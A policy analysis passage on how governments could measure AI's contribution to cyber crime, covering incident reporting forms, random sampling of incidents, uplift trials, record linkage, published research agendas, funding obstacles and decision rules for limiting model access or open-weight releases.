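An incident reporting form with a single yes-or-no box for AI use could do more harm than good. Suppose agencies receive 1,000 incident reports, and investigators look for AI in 100 of those incidents and find it in 30. With the yes-or-no box, the statistics would show AI in 3% of incidents. If the form also recorded whether anyone looked, they would show AI in 30% of the incidents examined. The true share across all 1,000 could differ from both figures, since investigators probably look for AI where they already suspect it, but the second form would at least show that 900 incidents were not examined.

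A useful field would therefore record several things separately:

- whether anyone looked for AI, and how thoroughly
- the finding, from no sign of AI to confirmed use
- the evidence, such as a developer's records, a seized computer or the pace of the attack
- the steps of the attack in which AI helped, and how much it did without a person

The form should record who carried out an attack separately from the finding on AI involvement. It should also give each incident a number that every organisation uses, to prevent double counting. The Hugging Face break-in showed that investigators need to be able to revise an entry and keep the old version.

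In its contribution to the Paris Peace Forum's paper on misuse, INTERPOL similarly asks for common terms, structured reports and trusted channels that protect investigations and personal data. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding AI to the formats that security teams already use, such as MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attack methods, instead of creating a parallel system. It also recommends reporting near misses, including attacks that a defender stopped just in time.

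Random sampling can correct the bias in which incidents investigators examine, which better forms cannot do. Researchers would draw 200 incidents at random from agencies' and insurers' records and spend about ten working days investigating each, whether or not anyone suspected that AI was used. If they found AI use in 30% of the sample, the true share among recorded incidents would probably be within about six percentage points of that, provided they could recognise AI use reliably.

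They probably could not, but they could measure how often they go wrong. Security teams could stage attacks on a cyber range, some with AI and some without, and give investigators the traces without telling them which was which. Suppose investigators recognise 60% of the attacks that used AI and wrongly flag 10% of the others. A finding of 30% in the real sample would then imply

$$\text{true share} = \frac{0.30 - 0.10}{0.60 - 0.10} = 40\%$$

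Repeating both parts each year would separate growth in attackers' use of AI from improvement in investigators' skill, which figures such as CrowdStrike's 89% combine. If the researchers also recorded each victim's losses, they could estimate the share of losses that came from incidents involving AI. The Paris Peace Forum notes that most published estimates do not isolate this share.

The study would give officials a rough ceiling on what a restriction could prevent. If AI made a substantial contribution to only 5% of ransomware cases, taking it away from every criminal would prevent at most about 5% of them now, though the share could grow. The sample would miss attacks that nobody reported. Data that police seize from criminals, as the FBI did from the Hive ransomware group, could identify some of those victims. The study would also miss AI use that left no trace, such as advice from an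 open-weight model that the attacker ran privately. Staged attacks of that kind would at least indicate how often investigators miss such use.

### Repeated trials and linked records

Governments would learn less from another uplift trial now than a year ago, because an agent has already solved every challenge in RAND's trial. If a government accepts that result, seeing a newer model repeat it on another weakly defended network is unlikely to change its policy.

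Trials would still be valuable for testing whether safeguards work and for studying fraud and sextortion, which intrusion trials do not cover. To test safeguards, researchers could give some novices the public version of a model, others a version without safeguards and the rest no AI. If novices with the public version did no better than those without AI, the developer would have a good argument for selling it widely. Ethical rules would limit fraud and sextortion trials, since researchers cannot threaten people or take their money.

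Matching AI developers' records with victims' records could provide the most direct evidence by linking a request to a chatbot to the attack that followed. A trusted intermediary could receive coded versions of file fingerprints and server addresses from both sides and reveal only the matches. Gekker and colleagues propose anonymising and combining records and limiting who can see them. They also note that competition law, liability and contracts may discourage companies from taking part.

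Simple coding does not protect internet addresses well enough. IPv4, the older and still common type, has only about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so someone who obtained the coded list could encode every address and match the results to the list to recover the originals. Stronger methods exist, but the intermediary would have to run them well and guard a database that criminals and spies would want.

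Searching so many records would also produce false matches. If the intermediary compared 10,000 incidents with 100 million conversations, even a rate of one false match per billion comparisons would produce 1,000 false matches. Investigators would have to check each one before anyone accused a customer. The intermediary also could not match anything done on a private open-weight model.

The programme ranks last because it is slow, expensive and easy for any large developer to block. Someone who thinks most serious criminals use commercial models under false names would reasonably rank it higher. A trial with two developers and one incident-response firm would test that view for much less money.

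### What the published agendas ask for

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI developers and government institutes. Its cyber priorities are better accounts of how attackers might use AI, harder capability tests, tools that favour defenders, faster patching, monitoring of groups of AI agents, tests of open models retrained for harm, and shared reporting of serious incidents.

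That list omits uplift studies, although the Consensus recommends them for biological and chemical weapons. Elsewhere, Casper and colleagues give cyber attacks as an example of what an uplift study can examine, so they don't consider the method unsuitable. Policy research was outside their scope, which helps explain why they list methods and tools without saying which government decision each would inform.

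Gekker and colleagues ranked their priorities by conducting five interviews, having 14 experts score each project's importance, and asking seven others to estimate the effort. Information and incident sharing came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. A project to link AI capabilities to their effects on society came eighth for cost-effectiveness. It would include a dataset of past cyber operations, recording the attackers' abilities and aims, the victim's defences and the outcome. The dataset would make comparisons easier, but it would overrepresent spectacular attacks if it relied on well-known cases. Adding the randomly sampled incidents would reduce that problem.

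The experts rated importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted ratings of 3, 4 and 5 to 1, 10 and 100, so a few top ratings can outweigh broad agreement. If two of the 14 experts gave a project a 5 and the rest gave it a 3, it would average about 15, while a project that all 14 rated 4 would average only 10. This method is sensible if a few projects really are ten times as important as the others.

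The researchers calculated cost-effectiveness by dividing importance by the effort required, then by the number of existing projects plus one. The calculation does not account for whether a result would change a decision. Several authors work for Irregular, which sells the kind of security testing that the agenda recommends, and specifications for such testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The experts gave the scores, not the authors, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias, but Irregular's staff helped design the method.

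Both agendas include shared incident reporting, better tests and more help for defenders, but neither lists a random sample of incidents or a measurement of how quickly organisations install patches among its priorities. Part of the reason is that Gekker and colleagues also cover the protection of AI systems, including model parameters that spies might steal. The National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026), a meeting for the US National Science Foundation, also sought research priorities for protecting AI systems. That work matters, but governments could not use it to determine how much AI helps criminals attack hospitals.

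The Paris Peace Forum's paper, *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI*, focuses on who funds research and what hinders it. It leaves the choice of topics to a roadmap that researchers and funders would agree on. The Forum promised first results for its November 2026 meeting, but web and news searches in early December found no published roadmap, so its priorities and any budget are still unknown.

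### What holds the research up

One independent researcher in Switzerland told the Forum that "we already broadly know what we need to study" but lack the shared means to do it. The agendas partly support this, since they agree on broad topics, but they leave open how to study them. Incident reporting, for example, could mean a yes-or-no box on a form or a random sample of incidents examined by tested investigators, and only the second would give a reliable estimate of the share involving AI.

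The Paris Peace Forum says that it and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, consulted researchers and funders in ten countries. Many of the obstacles they describe would affect all six programmes.

Developers decide who may study their strongest models, and can withdraw that permission. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber have opened models to more researchers and organisations. But researchers who depend on such a programme may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the developer, and a study that needs the same model for a year could lose access halfway through. Legal powers to demand access mostly benefit regulators and the evaluators they choose. Before awarding a grant, funders could ask developers to promise access for the whole study.

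Limited computing power is a problem in evaluations where a model's results keep improving as the computing budget grows. According to the Paris Peace Forum, evaluators with less computing power risk reporting the limits of their budget as the limits of the model. The amount needed varies by study. At $168 a run, the computing for 40 runs against live defenders would cost under $7,000, far less than the defenders' pay. Studies that retrain large open-weight models need much more computing power.

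The work also falls between cybersecurity, where specialists mostly reason from recorded incidents, and AI safety, where researchers try to anticipate capabilities that nobody has seen yet. Funders in each field use reviewers from that field. Researchers told the Forum that reviewers judged some work too applied for a research grant and too immature for an implementation grant. People who know both fields are rare, and AI companies offer them better pay and more computing power.

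Grants are also slow. A representative of a US foundation said that the time from the call for proposals to payment is probably five months at best, and that board approval and payments abroad are among the causes of delay. At the growth rate that AISI estimated, the task horizon of leading models more than doubles in that time. If the study then takes a year, the horizon will have grown about twelvefold between the call for proposals and the end of the study. In the earlier example, a five-month delay would reduce the study's value to the government by a third.

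Paris Peace Forum's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research* (2026) asked funders about moving faster by awarding grants within 30 days, inviting applications all year round and combining long-term funding with quick supplements. This combination would suit repeated trials and ranges, because the staff and the network would already be in place when a new model came out. One European foundation has chosen by lottery among applications that passed a quality check, but the Paris Peace Forum found no published example of this in research on AI and cyber security. A lottery would save time spent on fine distinctions that reviewers make unreliably anyway, but it would not speed up payments.

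Total funding is probably a smaller obstacle than these. A first round of the six programmes would cost about $14 million. In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation, a US charity, announced that it would spend $100 million over five years, or $20 million a year, on emerging technology and security. Protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled threats is a main priority, but the money will also fund other work. Public money is harder to get than it appears. The US evaluates models through its own agencies, and its national-security strategy for AI does not fund outside research. Italy has set aside up to €1 billion for AI and cyber security, but it invests the money in companies.

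The Forum also puts the ratio of spending on AI capabilities to spending on safety at 400 to 1. But the figures it uses, hundreds of billions of dollars of annual investment and about $200 million of charitable funding, give a ratio of at least 1,000 to 1. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts private investment in the US alone at $285.9 billion for 2025, more than 1,400 times the charitable total. Stanford HAI also reports that global corporate investment more than doubled in 2025, so any such ratio soon goes out of date.

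Neither ratio is good evidence of whether cyber research has enough money, so a negotiator should not quote the 400-to-1 figure. Both ratios leave out what governments and companies spend on safety, and the right budget depends on what the studies would cost and which decisions they could improve.

### From findings to decisions

Before the research starts, governments could agree on what they would do in response to each result. The figures in this table are examples, and each government would choose its own.

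| Decision | A finding in favour of the measure | A finding against it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access to the strongest models | They beat ordinary security staff in 60% of runs, and open-weight models do so in 10% | Open-weight models do almost as well |
| Delay or block an open-weight release | After harmful retraining, the model completes attacks that no available model can | Criminals can already get an equally capable model |
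| Require companies to report AI incidents | Reports lead to warnings that stop further attacks | Companies search less so that they have less to report |
| Pay for better defence | Engineers raise repair rates, and users install the patches | Repairs rise, but attacks on hospitals do not fall |

Limits on access resemble the example with a cost of 40. They have a serious drawback, which is that they keep useful tools from some defenders, and their benefit depends on facts that are still in doubt. Because they are reversible, a government can impose them for a year while the ranges and repair studies run. If the results show that defenders fix most flaws in time, wider access becomes more attractive.

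Nobody can take back an open-weight release, so a test can affect the decision to publish only if it comes first. Suppose publishing a model would bring benefits of 30, with a 20% chance that it also causes harm of 100. Publishing at once is worth 10 on average. Publishing only if the model passes a test that is right 80% of the time is worth 16.4, or 14.4 if the test delays publication by three months and reduces the benefits by a tenth. This is a strong reason to test models before release by retraining them for harmful tasks, as Casper and colleagues recommend, and to do it quickly.

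How much a government gains by blocking a release also depends on how soon another developer would publish an equally capable model. If a company abroad would do so four months later, the government gains only four months. Those months might still be valuable if hospitals used them to install patches, which is another reason to measure how fast hospitals do so.

Governments don't need to know how much uplift AI gives attackers before they introduce reporting duties, because a short standard form costs little and the reports help with other decisions. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) reports that participants in Paris talks in late 2026 already backed faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents. It is still uncertain how to design the duty. Countries could try different deadlines and levels of legal protection, then compare how many incidents companies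 find for themselves. A rise in reports might mean that companies are looking harder, so officials should not treat it as a failure.

Aid for defence can also begin now. Because most attacks exploit familiar weaknesses, as Hakmeh points out, patches, backups and monitoring would help hospitals even if AI added little to the threat. Research would still affect which kind of aid to fund. If paid engineers raise the repair rate from 12% to 30% and another round of AI scanning only adds to the queue of unrepaired flaws, the next grant should pay for engineers.
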